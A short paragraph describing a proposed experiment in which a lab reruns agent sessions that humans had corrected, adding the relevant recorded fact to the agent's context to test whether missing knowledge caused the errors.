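A lab could test whether missing knowledge is what limits its agents without training anything. It could take several hundred cases in which a person corrected an agent, and check whether the lab's records already contained the fact behind each correction. Where they did, it could rerun the session with that record in the agent's context. If the agent then got it right on its own, the missing knowledge was the problem, and the lab would know roughly how much human correction perfect retraining could remove. If the agent made the same mistake again, training on that record probably wouldn't help either.
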